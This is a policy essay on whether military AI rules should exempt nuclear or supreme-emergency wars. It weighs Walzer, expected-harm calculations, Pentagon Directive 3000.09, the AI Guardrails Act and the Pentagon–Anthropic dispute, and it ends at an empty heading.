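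Walzer's doctrine falls between an excuse and a permission. He thinks a leader in a true supreme emergency must act, which goes beyond excusing the act. Yet he also calls the act a crime for which the leader must accept responsibility, and a permission would deny that there was any crime. "We say yes and no, right and wrong", he writes. For the wording of a rule, though, his doctrine works like an excuse, because the prohibition stays unchanged and people judge the breach afterwards.

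Walzer illustrates this with Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942. After the war, Britain gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to Harris. Westminster Abbey has a plaque naming the fighter pilots who died, but none for the bomber pilots, whose losses were far heavier. Walzer finds this cruel and thinks Churchill deserved a full share of the blame. He still believes the snub went a small way towards restoring Britain's commitment to the rules it had broken. If the law had exempted wars of survival, Britain would have had no violation to disown.

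The difference would also matter in the missile case. Without an exemption, a government that released its drones would have broken its promise. Its parliament, its courts and other states, if they survived, could ask whether the warning was real, whether officers could have approved the attacks, and whether the drones made any difference. Under an exemption, they could ask only whether the war qualified. In peacetime, an exemption would also let armed forces buy drones for unsupervised attacks and train with them, expecting to use them lawfully. They could not plan around an excuse that depends on facts still unknown.

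Churchill's use of the phrase "supreme emergency" is a reason not to settle the matter in advance. He applied it to Britain's situation in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish ore. Walzer answers that Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and that Britain was hoping for a quick victory. He calls Churchill's use of the phrase "rhetorical heightening", meant to get past the limits in the rules of war. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore shipments continued for the rest of the war. If the law had exempted supreme emergencies, the same rhetoric might have served as a legal basis for the mining.

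The first of two good replies in defense of a written permission is that excuses are unfair to subordinates. Harris did what his government wanted and then took the blame, and a drone operator in a nuclear war could fare worse. A waiver would largely answer this complaint, because the minister who signed it would bear the responsibility.

The other reply is that a state cannot improvise its means of survival, so it needs to know beforehand what it may use. Walzer accepts some preparation for terrible acts. Hendrickson points out in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence, although it rests on a threat to kill millions of noncombatants. But Walzer defended the threat as a way to prevent such acts, whereas an exemption would authorise them. To use his defence, a government would have to show that unsupervised drones deter an enemy whom its nuclear missiles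 do not. Supporters of automatic nuclear retaliation do claim that it deters, so that system has to be judged separately.

Walzer's doctrine may therefore justify a leader who breaks a rule, but it gives no good reason to remove the rule beforehand.

### Credibility

The credibility argument starts from what armies will actually do, whatever they may be entitled to do:

1. Armed forces take a body of rules seriously partly because they expect the rules to hold in practice.
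2. No state that faces destruction will give up a weapon that might save it.
3. Everyone therefore expects states to break rules on military AI in a general nuclear war.
4. That expectation weakens respect for related rules, including those that armies could keep in smaller wars.
5. An exemption would remove the expected breach and so protect the remaining rules.

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin doubted that any ban on bombing would work. He wrote that a man with his back to the wall and a weapon in his hand will use it, "whatever undertaking he has given about it". Walzer objects that people do not always attack the innocent to save themselves, and that we often say they have a duty to accept the risk. He also argues that a state usually survives losing a war, so Baldwin's comparison applies to far fewer wars than Baldwin supposed.

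A 1941 opinion poll that Walzer cites also counts against Baldwin. About three-quarters of people in rural northern areas that bombing had barely touched wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45 percent in central London. The people in most danger were less eager to drop restraint, but they were not giving the orders, and we cannot infer from a poll what a cabinet would do in a nuclear war. The record of states that fought for survival is better evidence, and it is mixed enough to need separate treatment.

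Even if every state would break the rule, the argument holds only if the expected breach weakens other rules. Supporters would have to produce evidence for this empirical claim. The World Court's opinion offers mild evidence against it. The Court noted that treaties on the conduct of war contained clauses allowing states to withdraw and that no state had ever used one, according to the United Nations summary. States evidently saw some value in remaining bound by rules that many people expected them to break. An exemption could also damage respect for the rules, because states would be officially declaring that human control is optional when it becomes a disadvantage.

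*Banning Autonomous Weapons*, by the legal scholar O’Connell, describes two camps in the debate over such weapons. One would reinterpret or modify any norm that slows a military down. The other would not bend legal principles, because it thinks security depends on respect for them. The credibility argument combines both positions, since an exemption would modify a norm to preserve respect for law. That can make sense for a rule that states could not obey even if they tried, but a general nuclear war does not make every military AI norm impossible to obey. For example, an army can finish testing its weapons years before such a war begins.

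### Participation

The participation argument treats the exemption as a price:

1. A treaty on military AI achieves little unless the most heavily armed states join it.
2. Some of those states will refuse any treaty that restricts them in a nuclear war.
3. They would join if the treaty exempted such a war.
4. The treaty would still cover every other war, and those are the wars that states actually fight.

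The case for an exemption starts from something like the argument Vice-President Schwebel of the World Court made in his 1996 dissent. He wrote that the nuclear powers and their supporters represent the bulk of the world's power, and that General Assembly resolutions passed over their continued opposition are a sign of ineffectual lawmaking. Judge Shi replied that these states are a small part of the international community and that the law treats all states as equals. Shi is right about how law gains authority, but a treaty on autonomous weapons that no major military power joined would restrain few of the weapons that matter.

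The bargain also has a precedent. Under the treaties of Tlatelolco and Rarotonga, which cover Latin America and the South Pacific, nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons in those regions but reserved the right to use them in certain circumstances. Neither the treaties' parties nor the Security Council objected. Because these reservations depend on the circumstances of the war, they resemble a conflict exemption more closely than the 1977 understandings on Additional Protocol I do. The regions probably gained from accepting them, since a promise with exceptions was better than none.

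The claim that an exemption would bring reluctant states into an agreement is hard to support. The United States and Russia oppose a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in any war, and there are no reports of a government offering to join in return for a nuclear war exemption. Volpi Hiebert describes China's position on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous, so it is hard to say what concession would persuade it to join.

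Britain and France fit the argument better, since they accepted the UN's general resolution on military AI and rejected only the one on nuclear command. But a treaty could satisfy them by leaving out nuclear weapons while still covering conventional weapons in a nuclear war. Weeramantry objected in 1996 that one conflict cannot have two sets of laws, one for nuclear weapons and one for all others. Western states have operated under something close to that since 1977, and this split weakens a treaty less than a clause that also exempts every drone and gun.

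The participation argument therefore supports an exemption only as a concession in a negotiation. A negotiator who accepts the argument should leave the exemption out of the first draft and grant it only in exchange for a particular state's commitment to join.

### Proportion

The last argument compares the harm that a rule prevents with the harm that a nuclear war does anyway:

1. People should approve attacks mainly because machines make mistakes and kill people who should have lived.
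2. In a general nuclear war, warheads kill so many people that these mistakes barely change the total.
3. Supervision has a military cost. A drone that must wait for approval is useless, for example, once the enemy jams its radio link.
4. A state may drop a rule that prevents little harm at a high cost.

Harris defended the later bombing of German cities with a similar calculation, claiming that it would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer answers that saving others does not by itself justify deliberately killing innocent people. To show how bizarre such accounting is, he imagines a planner who decides to kill exactly 278,966 civilians to spare a larger but unknown number. The proportion argument is weaker than Harris's, because Harris at least claimed that the deaths he caused would prevent others. The proportion argument excuses deaths from unsupervised drones because other people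 are dying elsewhere, even if the drone deaths save no one.

The harm from an attack should not be measured against the destruction in the rest of the war. If a drone fires on forty soldiers who are trying to surrender, their deaths are no less serious because a city 300 kilometres away has been destroyed. The legal rule of proportionality likewise applies to each attack separately, so deaths elsewhere in the war do not count.

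A narrower version of the argument is sound. If a warhead will hit a base within minutes, an unsupervised weapon defending that base can do little harm that the warhead would not do anyway. But this reasoning applies only to that base and those few minutes, while exempting the whole war would allow unsupervised weapons on every front until it ended.

Some people do not think mistakes are the main reason for human control. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the organisation's law and policy blog, cites Pope Leo XIV, who warned in May 2026 that handing decisions over force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. If a machine wrongs a person by choosing to kill them, the wrong is the same however many others die. This will not persuade those who care only about the number of deaths, but they still have reason to keep the rule on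 nuclear launch. A machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could kill more people than any drone, so the proportion argument implies that a state should give up that rule last.

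## The case for applying the rules in every war

People who want military AI norms to apply in every war argue that rules matter most where the stakes are highest, as the case of a mistaken nuclear launch suggests. High stakes alone prove little, because a rule doesn't protect anyone if everyone breaks it. Supporters also need to estimate how often states would have to follow a rule in a nuclear war for it to be worth having there.

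The Red Cross and many governments publicly defend rules without a wartime exception, mostly on legal and humanitarian grounds. The argument from expected harm is a reconstruction, and their position does not commit them to it.

### What a rule is worth in a nuclear war

Let p be the chance that a certain kind of war breaks out in the next ten years, k the chance that armed forces follow the rule in that war, and H the number of lives they save by following it. The expected benefit of covering that kind of war is then:

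p × k × H

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a large conventional war is 0.1, armies follow the rule half the time, and following it saves 10,000 lives. Applying the rule to conventional war would then save 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 500 lives on average.

Suppose also that the chance of a general nuclear war is only 0.005, and that states would follow the rule in 2 percent of such wars. But following it would save 10 million lives, perhaps because an officer would realise that a report of a second attack was false, where an automatic system would have responded by destroying twenty more cities. Covering nuclear war would then save an expected 0.005 × 0.02 × 10 million = 1,000 lives, twice as many as covering conventional war.

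With these figures, even 1 percent compliance in a nuclear war would be worth as much as 50 percent compliance in a conventional one. So someone could agree with Baldwin that a man with his back to the wall will nearly always use whatever weapon he has, and still want the rule to apply to him.

The result depends heavily on the rule. A rule on nuclear launch could plausibly save 10 million lives, but a rule that a person must approve each drone attack on soldiers is much less likely to save that many. If following the drone rule in a nuclear war saved 100,000 lives, extending the rule to nuclear war would save only 10 lives in expectation. That is still a reason to extend it, provided that doing so has no drawbacks elsewhere.

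### If covering nuclear war weakens the rule elsewhere

Defenders of the exemption can reply with the credibility argument, which holds that officers who expect a rule to collapse in a nuclear war will also take it less seriously in smaller wars. Suppose covering nuclear war lowers compliance in conventional wars from 0.5 to 0.3. The rules would then save 300 lives in those wars instead of 500. The table compares the totals, again with invented figures.

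| Scope of the rule | Conventional war | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war exempt | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| All wars, 2% nuclear compliance, no loss elsewhere | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All wars, 2% nuclear compliance, conventional compliance down to 0.3 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| All wars, 0.2% nuclear compliance, conventional compliance down to 0.3 | 300 | 100 | 400 |

If states would follow the rule in only 0.2 percent of nuclear wars, the exemption saves more lives. At 0.4 percent, the two options save the same number of lives. Nobody can tell from history whether the rate would be 0.4 percent or 2 percent, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a general nuclear war.

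The reply is a stronger objection to the drone rule than to the launch rule. If 100,000 lives are at stake, states would have to follow the drone rule in 40 percent of nuclear wars to make up for a loss of 200 lives elsewhere. So if the loss is real, the formula supports keeping the launch rule in every war but may support exempting nuclear war from the drone rule.

The loss may not be real. An exemption could also lower compliance in conventional wars if governments claimed it in wars it was never meant to cover, and the 200 lives would then count against the exemption.

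### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the harm that obeying a rule can cause. A drone that waits for approval, for example, may give an enemy crew time to launch a missile at a city. If C is the number of lives lost by obeying the rule, the benefit becomes p × k × (H − C). When C is larger than H, obeying the rule loses more lives than it saves, and better compliance increases the loss. Defenders of the exemption believe this is true of some rules in a nuclear war, and the invented figures are not evidence against that belief.

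Governments are most likely to follow a rule when they think they will lose little by it, so the few nuclear wars in which they follow it are probably not the ones in which following it would be disastrous. But they may misjudge how much they will lose, and the rule may save fewer lives in the cases where it is easy to follow.

The formula also treats the chance of war as fixed, although rules on nuclear command could change it. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. A rule that raised or lowered the chance of such a war by one in 100,000 would change the expected death toll by 1,000, as many lives as the launch rule saves during the war in the example. A rule's effect on whether war starts could easily outweigh its effects during the war. Human control could make war less likely by catching false alarms, or more likely if an enemy thought it could destroy the leadership before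 anyone ordered a counterattack.

A more careful version would also count only the compliance the rule causes. If a government would keep people in charge of its missiles anyway, the rule saves nobody in that country.

These gaps make the totals unreliable, but the formula still shows why one common objection, that states will usually break a rule in a nuclear war, is insufficient. A critic has to show that states would almost never follow the rule, that covering such wars weakens it elsewhere, or that obeying it does more harm than good.

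### Restraint after the first explosion

One nuclear war might end after ten warheads hit remote bases, and another after thousands hit cities. In June 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and not its cities, to give the enemy a reason to spare American ones. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this reasoning in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An enemy whose cities are still standing has something left to lose, and an enemy government that can still give orders can tell its forces to stop.

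Rules on military AI could help wars end by requiring that autonomous weapons can be recalled. For a ceasefire to work, forces on both sides have to hear about it and obey. A drone that attacks any soldier it detects will continue until it runs out of fuel or ammunition, unless its designers gave it a way to receive and verify a recall. Most soldiers who lose contact can notice that the shooting has stopped and ask why, although people can miss a ceasefire too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the news of Japan's surrender was a trick.

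Automatic retaliation is more dangerous. Even if two governments agreed to stop, a warhead already in flight might explode and trigger a launch that neither wanted.

Human approval also makes it easier for enemies to understand each other's intentions. Suppose a government has decided to spare the enemy's leaders, but an autonomous weapon identifies their bunker as an ordinary headquarters and destroys it. The enemy would probably conclude that the government killed its leaders deliberately, and might respond with all its remaining weapons. A person approving the attack could make the same mistake, but could at least know about the decision to spare the leaders.

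The main objection is that nobody may be able to control a nuclear war for long. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command posts, satellites and communication links were more vulnerable than the missiles, so leaders would probably lose control early. If he was right, a plan for limited nuclear war may be unworkable, and dangerous if it makes leaders more willing to start one.

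Yet the loss of communications is also a reason to keep the drone rule. If a person must approve each attack, a drone that loses contact stops attacking. Under an exemption, it may carry on, so the war becomes harder to stop as the command network breaks down. The rule's drawback is that an enemy could disable a whole fleet of drones by cutting their links, and would have more reason to attack those links first. A government might accept that risk for drones that hunt soldiers, but probably not for the guns defending its last airfield.

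### A law for emergencies

Another argument for covering every war, which doesn't depend on counting lives, is that IHL was written for situations in which people are already trying to kill each other. States have often fought for survival under it, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to respect them "in all circumstances". A state therefore cannot treat extreme danger as something that was unforeseen when the law was written.

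An early military code allowed an exception for emergencies that later rules left out. The jurist Francis Lieber wrote the code in 1863 for the Union army in the American Civil War, when the survival of the United States was in doubt. He generally required soldiers to spare enemies who surrendered, but he let a commander "in great straits" refuse to take prisoners if they would endanger his own force. The Hague Regulations, which states adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, forbid any declaration that no prisoners will be taken, without that exception.

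Lieber's code also contains some support for an exemption. In a passage on martial law, he wrote that saving the country is "paramount to all other considerations". The idea that survival comes first is as old as the modern law of war, but later treaties did not turn it into a general exception.

States allowed for military necessity within particular rules. The Hague Regulations forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible, so an officer with four minutes to check a target has to do less checking than one with four days. Other rules, such as the ban on killing prisoners, have no exception because states did not think necessity could justify breaking them. A government that claims necessity exempts it from the whole body of law is asking for an exception that states already wrote into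 some rules and deliberately left out of others.

New military AI norms could follow existing law by writing necessity into particular rules. A rule might require an officer to check a machine's recommendation as far as time allows, and it would then need no separate exemption for nuclear war. A flat requirement that a person approve each attack lacks this flexibility. The structure of existing law is a good reason to write AI rules this way, but it doesn't show that every proposed rule has the balance right.

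### The rejection of Kriegsräson

Some nineteenth-century German jurists defended a general exception to the laws of war. Under their doctrine, called Kriegsräson (roughly "reason of war"), an army could break those laws when obeying them would put it in extreme danger or prevent it from winning. The army itself would judge whether this was the case.

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected this kind of reasoning in February 1948, in the Hostages Case. The defendants were Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other generals who had commanded German forces in south-eastern Europe. Troops there had killed hostages and prisoners in reprisal for partisan attacks, under orders to kill as many as a hundred people for one dead German soldier. The judges thought the law of the time allowed the execution of hostages in rare cases, but not on this scale and without trial. The generals also pleaded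 necessity, and the judges answered: "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules." They added that an army must follow the law even if it loses the war as a result, and they sentenced List to life in prison.

The same judges accepted necessity as a defense where the rule itself allowed for it. Another defendant, General Lothar Rendulic, had burned houses across northern Norway as his army retreated in late 1944, because he believed Soviet troops were close behind. They were not, and the judges found that the destruction had been unnecessary. They convicted him of other charges but acquitted him of this one because he had honestly thought the destruction was necessary, given what he knew at the time.

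Rendulic's acquittal suggests that a leader who ordered a nuclear attack after software produced a convincing false warning could also claim an honest belief. Courts that judge officers by what they knew can do little about bad information, which is a good reason for rules to cover the systems that inform a decision as well as the decision itself.

The ruling does not make a conflict exemption unlawful. The generals wanted to escape rules that Germany had already accepted, whereas states writing a new AI norm may agree on any exceptions that leave existing IHL intact. The tribunal was also a court of the victors that never tried the Allied bombing of cities, and the World Court later declined to rule on whether a state's survival could ever justify using nuclear weapons. But the judges objected more specifically to the generals' claim that they alone could decide what was necessary, and a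 government that could declare its own war exempt would have the same power.

### The governments that reject an exception

Mexico and the other states behind resolution 80/23 want human control because they think AI is most dangerous when leaders are deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly expressed concern in the resolution's preamble that AI could reduce human oversight, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to respond, especially in critical stages such as the "decision to launch". An exemption for nuclear war would therefore remove the requirement for human control when these states think it is most needed.

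In November 2026, Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, warned that fast AI processing could reduce deliberation and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that month that only people may ever decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

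These statements concern nuclear command, so they support only part of the case for applying every rule in every war. A government could agree with them and still want to release its drones from human control once a nuclear war began.

The parties to the nuclear ban treaty have promised never to use nuclear weapons "under any circumstances", even when a state's survival is at stake. At their review conference in December 2026, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and described nuclear weapons as a threat to the security of every state, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also warned that AI in command and early warning systems "could elevate the risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

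These states see human control only as a precaution until nuclear weapons are gone. Their argument is consistent, but it will not persuade a government that thinks its survival depends on deterrence. The danger of a false alarm is a better argument for such a government, because it is a reason to keep people in control even if deterrence works.

### The Red Cross

The Red Cross opposes exceptions partly because of what its staff saw in 1945. Fritz Bilfinger, an ICRC delegate, telegraphed from Hiroshima that 80 percent of the hospitals were destroyed or badly damaged. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which includes 191 national societies, recalled his telegram at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Movement said nuclear-armed states must reduce the risk of nuclear use "not in spite of the current international security situation, but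 because of it". It treats extreme danger as a reason to adopt rules, contrary to defenders of an exemption, who would relax them.

The ICRC holds that IHL fully applies to nuclear weapons, whether a state uses them "for offensive or defensive purposes". A state defending its existence therefore has the same legal duties as its attacker. In a working paper for the conference, *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026), the ICRC called the consequences of a nuclear detonation too catastrophic for the risk ever to be acceptable, whether the detonation happened "by accident, miscalculation or design". Human control could prevent some accidents and miscalculations but not a deliberate launch, so the ICRC also wants states to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

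The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, applies similar reasoning to war in general. She told the Security Council in May 2026 that wars without rules turn "wars between combatants into wars against civilians" (*ICRC president: We can no longer pretend*). When she returned to the Council on 24 November, she used the title of her speech to demand that no weapon, technology or method of war put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control", according to the ICRC. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that she said every attack needs human judgement, even if a machine could apply IHL accurately.

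That last claim goes further than the argument from expected harm. If human judgement matters only because machines make mistakes, the case for it weakens as machines improve, and some future system might deserve more trust than an exhausted officer in a bunker. Better machines would not change Spoljaric's position, because she thinks people must remain responsible for using force. But her position is also harder to justify to a government that could save a city by letting a more accurate machine decide. Unlike the ICRC, a government has cities to defend, and it may feel that its responsibility for its people comes first.

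The ICRC's proposals would cause fewer of these conflicts than the principle suggests. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants them to ban unpredictable ones and restrict the rest, Anews reports. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems", the ICRC official Cordula Droege said after the Geneva conference, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. She asked for "red lines that should never be crossed". These proposals would allow missile interceptors in any war, including a nuclear one, if they behaved predictably and stayed within the restrictions.

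## The case for exempting particular tasks instead of whole wars

The middle position extends the ICRC's allowance for interceptors to military AI norms in general. Every rule stays in force in every war, but a rule may exclude a defined task, or a named official may waive it in a particular case. The position exists mostly as practice, in a Pentagon directive, a Senate bill and an AI company's draft contracts, so part of the argument for it has to be reconstructed.

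A good reason to write exceptions around tasks is that the consequences of a machine's failure depend on its task, not on the size of the war. Suppose an interceptor stops three warheads out of ten. The other seven arrive, as they would have if nobody had fired. Now suppose a drone identifies enemy soldiers correctly seven times out of ten. Its other three attacks kill farmers, medics or soldiers who had surrendered. A poor interceptor is therefore usually better than none, but a poor drone can do more harm than having no drone at all. This is true in both a border skirmish and a nuclear war.

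Officers can also tell more easily whether a task is exempt than whether a war is. A ship's captain knows whether the ship's guns are firing at an incoming missile, but it is a political judgement whether the nation's survival is at stake.

Interceptors sometimes kill people by mistake. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The word "defence" could also cover attacks on people, because a drone that kills a launch crew prevents a missile attack too. Rules should therefore define an exempt task by what the weapon may shoot at, not by the operation's purpose.

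### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bans no autonomous weapon outright, even one that attacks people. An officer proposing a new weapon would work through its rules on senior review roughly like this:

1. If a person chooses every target and the weapon only homes in on it, the directive calls the weapon semi-autonomous, and it needs no senior review.
2. If the weapon chooses targets itself, it may still be on the list of excused tasks. The list covers supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases and vessels, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations. Both may fire only at objects. It also covers non-lethal measures against objects, such as jamming a radar. "Supervised" means that an operator can watch the weapon and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
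3. Any other autonomous weapon needs three approvals before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
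5. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review.

None of these steps depends on the kind of war. In the earlier missile case, the guns around the government's bases would be on the exempt list. The drones over enemy garrisons would not be, so officials would have to review them before fielding them, probably years before the war. The waiver would matter only if someone wanted to rush a new weapon into use.

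The exceptions look generous partly because the directive requires so little. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the result an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Exemption from a review is also a much smaller concession than exemption from a ban. A treaty that required human approval for every attack would need a narrower list of exceptions than the Pentagon's, because each one would exempt a weapon from the treaty's central rule.

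The 2023 version is probably still in force. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for updating it, which fell on 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the memorandum also ordered a review every year after the first update. CSIS wants the new text to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agrees, it will also have to decide whether the list of exemptions covers the software behind an interceptor or only the interceptor.

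### The AI Guardrails Act

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to fire autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). Her office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Like the Red Cross's position, that reasoning would still apply if AI improved.

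The defence secretary could waive the bill's limit on autonomous weapons by showing "extraordinary circumstances" that affect national security, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. An unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, adds that the secretary must sign the waiver in writing and may not delegate the decision, and it describes five-day notifications with classified annexes. Neither account mentions a waiver for nuclear launch. If they are right, the secretary could lift the limit on autonomous weapons in an emergency, but the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would hold even in a nuclear war, when an exemption for extreme conflicts would remove it.

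A waiver is valuable mostly because one person is answerable for it, and barring delegation ensures that. The Department of Homeland Security took a different approach in its own AI policy, which now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the policy's prohibited uses, as long as the exception is lawful and the officer documents the reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). This makes the prohibitions closer to default settings, because a mid-ranking official can lift them.

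But a waiver that only one person can sign is badly suited to a nuclear war, in which that person may be dead or out of contact. Pentagon officials might therefore ask the secretary to sign one in peacetime for use in a future war, and it would then work as a conflict exemption that no legislature had voted for. Congress could prevent this by making each waiver expire after a few weeks and requiring it to name a current threat.

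Parts of the bill have moved into the annual defence authorisation bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would categorically ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Unlike the 2022 pledge by the three Western nuclear powers, the committee's ban therefore does not cover the analysis behind a launch decision, and a president could still lawfully choose from a target list written by software.

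Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that, for other weapons, the committee's draft bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09 and just as easy to interpret loosely. Slotkin's original wording is better for extreme wars because a secretary would have to sign a document and tell Congress in order to escape it, whereas a commander could relax the committee's standard by interpreting it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the final bill was still unsettled in October, after the committee had finished its work.

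### The Pentagon's scenarios

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when two parties try to write task exemptions one scenario at a time. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military work always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

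Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, tried to show that the ban on autonomous warfare was unworkable. He told the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026) that he had asked Anthropic to imagine hundreds of drones descending on a base at night while the soldiers slept. No human could stop them, but an AI-guided laser might. Michael said Anthropic granted an exception. He then asked about hypersonic missiles, with ninety seconds to respond. By his account, the company said this might be an exception too, but that he should call each time.

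Anthropic's spokesperson denied the part about calling and told Semafor that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael says that twenty people in the room could confirm his version. The reports also differ on details. Semafor dates the exchange to early December 2025. A Washington Post article from late February, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, dates it to January and says Michael asked about an intercontinental ballistic missile. The article treats this as the meeting Semafor had reported, so one of the dates is probably wrong, though Michael may have raised the question more than once. The contract drafts, which the two sides exchanged by email from December to March, would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

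By both accounts, Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should decide unforeseen cases, not about the wartime emergency itself.

Michael answered that nobody could write the list. He said on a podcast that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict what the Pentagon might use AI for over the next twenty years, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," another Pentagon official complained to Semafor.

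This is a serious objection to exceptions by scenario, but a weaker one to exceptions by task. The drone swarm and hypersonic missile scenarios both involve shooting down an uncrewed object on its way to a target. One clause could cover both, along with many attacks that nobody has imagined. Michael's own department, the Pentagon, had already written a rule with such an exception. Directive 3000.09 requires three officials, including the holder of Michael's post, to approve weapons before formal development unless they are on an excused list. A supervised laser that defends a base against a drone swarm fits that list almost exactly.

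His other example, interceptors in orbit, supports the objection better. The Pentagon wants them for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. Because they would protect a continent, they are hard to describe as local defence of a base or vessel, so they are probably not on the directive's list of weapons excused from senior review. Officials first wrote that list in 2012 and did not anticipate an important defensive weapon. But the directive requires only senior review for such a weapon, and the Pentagon could add orbital interceptors to the list during the yearly revisions that the White House has ordered. Officials would then need to look only one year ahead instead of twenty. A treaty would be harder to amend, which is an argument for describing tasks in general terms or for letting the parties revise an annex without reopening the whole text.

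Ninety seconds is also too short for a phone call, so if Anthropic did ask for one, Michael was right to refuse. When a machine must act within seconds, any exception it relies on has to be in force beforehand. The exception also should not depend on a company, whose staff cannot judge a missile warning and do not answer to voters for the result. But these are objections to a waiver that a company grants during an attack, and a clause that permitted missile defence in advance would answer them.

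### Reliability

Anthropic kept its limit mainly because it thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told Michael in an email of 15 January that the company had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

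A war for survival does not make the model more reliable. If Claude confuses medics with riflemen in peacetime exercises, it will also confuse them in a nuclear war, probably more often, because smoke, jamming and damaged sensors will make them harder to tell apart. The reliability argument is therefore stronger against exempting whole conflicts than against exempting interceptors. But a desperate government might accept a poor weapon if it had no better one. That may be sensible when a failed shot wastes only the shot, as with most interceptors, but it is harder to defend when each failure kills someone who posed no threat.

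The argument will also no longer hold once the models improve. Anthropic had another objection, and told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Michael can reasonably reply that a government accountable to voters has a better claim than a supplier to decide which values govern its weapons. Anthropic accepted part of this. In February Amodei said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

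The Pentagon kept its own rule for nuclear launch even while it demanded freedom from a supplier's rules. A senior official said that a human would remain in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons and that no policy under consideration would change this. The department's spokesmen did not agree on what they wanted on autonomy. Sean Parnell, the chief spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A week later Michael said that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy.

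### Where the dispute stands

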